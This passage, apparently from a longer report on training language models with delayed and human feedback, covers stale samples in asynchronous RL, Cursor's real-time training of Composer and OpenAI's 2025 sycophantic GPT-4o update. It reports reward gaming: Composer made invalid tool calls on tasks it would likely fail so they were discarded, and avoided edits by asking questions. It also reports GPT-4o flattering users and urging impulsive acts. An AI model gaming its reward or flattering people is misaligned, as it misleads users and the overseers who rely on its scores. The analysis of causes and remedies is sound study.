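A run's stability depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates between copies. This makes sense because the product limits how far the policy can move from the copy. A designer who makes new copies half as often should therefore halve the learning rate. Kulkarni and colleagues' theory of delayed losses led to similar advice, though for a different kind of delay.

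Halving the learning rate may only postpone the collapse. In the unstable runs, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, and performance could improve before the collapse. With the lowest learning rate in the table and a new copy every 32 updates, the collapse came after update 300. Lowering the rate by another fifth kept the 3-billion-parameter model stable for about 1,400 updates. Most settings were run only once, but repeats of the least frequent schedule gave the same collapse times.

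Stale answers cause trouble partly because of how programs correct for them. As in Deep COACH, a program can weight each answer by how much likelier the current policy is to write it. An answer may contain hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the differences multiply. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% likelier, the whole answer has become about 145 times likelier. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few heavily weighted answers then dominate the update. They measured this with the effective sample size, for which the standard formula is

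$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. If 99 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the 100 answers carry only as much information as about 8.5 equally weighted ones. Their method makes smaller updates when this number falls, and kept training stable even with answers 128 steps old.

Other corrections also work. In *GAC* (2026), plain GRPO lost accuracy at a staleness of 16 and collapsed at 32. A corrected version averaged 53.7% on reasoning tests at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% for training without staleness. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a method designed to train on old answers matched or beat ordinary GRPO on maths and programming. The limits that Song and colleagues found therefore apply to plain GRPO, not to asynchronous training in general.

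A little staleness may still slow learning. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model learned more slowly over its first 400 steps when the researchers allowed older answers into training. *DORA* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about answers up to three updates old. Fresh answers were right 58.9% of the time and answers one update old 55.6%, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the policy updates. The comparison shows that the older answers were just as good, but not that a policy learns equally well from them.

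Programs checked the answers in the main asynchronous experiments, and a correct answer stays correct as it ages. People and reward models add a separate delay, because their standards or accuracy can change as the policy changes. Anthropic therefore can't infer from a tolerance of 16 or even 128 updates whether it could wait two weeks between rounds of human feedback instead of one.

### Cursor's five-hour rounds

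Companies can also collect feedback from people using their products. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, described its method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that an online course by Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026. They report that the company can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours.

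Each round starts with billions of tokens from users' work with the current version of the model. A program turns users' reactions, such as keeping the suggested code or complaining in their next message, into rewards. The researchers update the model, test it, and release it if nothing has become significantly worse.

Short rounds keep the feedback on behaviour close to the current policy's. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older behaviour would make the model more likely to exaggerate a habit until it is no longer useful. Rounds can be short because users typically react within an hour.

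Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. The first two measures closely resemble the rewards used in training, so they can't show whether the code was better in ways users didn't notice.

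The model also learned to avoid bad feedback. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example earns nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

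Composer also learned to ask the user a question when an edit was risky, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. That was harder to fix, because a question is sometimes the right response. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and adjusted the reward until the rate of edits stabilised.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to detect than simulated tasks do, because people who want working code complain when they don't get it. That is plausible for faults users can see, although the company's monitoring, rather than complaints, caught the drop in edits.

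### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

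The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed memory and how the model used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, but it didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

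A new reward can reverse the model's preference even if it has less weight than the old one. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the new reward has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.86 and the flattering one 0.66. At 50%, the frank answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. The two tie at 40%, and the flattering answer scores higher at any weight above that.

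Ratings also come only from readers who choose to click. Suppose 80% of readers are satisfied with a frank answer and 60% with a flattering one. Suppose also that 1% of satisfied readers click thumbs-up on the frank answer and 4% on the flattering one, while 2% of dissatisfied readers click thumbs-down on either. Then 67% of the clicks on the frank answer are positive, compared with 75% on the flattering one. The flattering answer is rated higher, even though it satisfies fewer readers, because those it does satisfy are more likely to click.

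OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged.

### How a model can learn to influence its judge

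Training on approval rewards anything that raises approval. A model can score higher by writing better answers or by changing what the judge sees, believes or feels, and it can do the latter without intending to. If answers that reassure users get higher scores, for whatever reason, training makes such answers more common.

Composer's two tricks changed what the judge saw. One removed likely failures from the data, and the other left the user with no code to reject. The GPT-4o update probably did more to change how users felt about the answers. In both cases, users' reactions were part of the reward, so more clicks or complaints of the same kind would not necessarily have corrected the model.

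A judge can also believe a wrong answer because it sounds convincing, as in the 2024 study of "unintended sophistry" described earlier. Bai and colleagues had already seen this weakness in their crowdworkers, who often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. One of their reward models scored a detailed but inaccurate account of US elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers had written both answers, so this shows that the reward model could make this error, but not that a policy had learned to exploit it.

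One remedy is to combine approval with a signal that persuasion can't change. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this by adding maths problems that a program marks to training on everyday requests. All scores in the table are percentages or benchmark points, and GPT-4o judged the last two columns.

| Training signal | Maths accuracy | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
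| Reward model only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Program only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on the reward model alone made the answers more appealing, but maths accuracy fell by 12 points. Adding the program's marks prevented that drop and improved the scores for everyday requests. The experiment didn't measure flattery, though, and no program can mark most personal advice right or wrong. GPT-4o's training already mixed several signals, so the mixture also has to give enough weight to the signals that flattery can't raise.

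Filters can catch a bad version before release if they test for the right fault. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over concerns such as deception or personality, even when A/B test results look good. Release tests work best when their results don't depend on the approval the model has learned to win. Their results also shouldn't be used as training rewards, because the model may then learn to pass the tests without improving.

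The third approach is to ask people later, when they know how the advice turned out. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI attributes the faulty update to too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI announces changes in its two statements but doesn't report whether they worked.

Suppose a model tells users to quit their jobs, and 90% approve when they first read the answer but only 40% still approve a month later. A more cautious answer might get 70% approval at first and 75% after a month. A model trained on the immediate ratings would learn to encourage quitting, while one trained on the later ratings would learn to be cautious.

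Waiting a month for ratings, however, brings back problems that judging finished answers had removed. A developer who waits for each round of ratings gets 12 rounds a year, while Cursor's schedule allows about 1,750. By the time the ratings arrive, the developer may have replaced the rated policy several times. If the user had 40 conversations that month and gives one rating for all of them, the program again has to work out which answer the rating was about.
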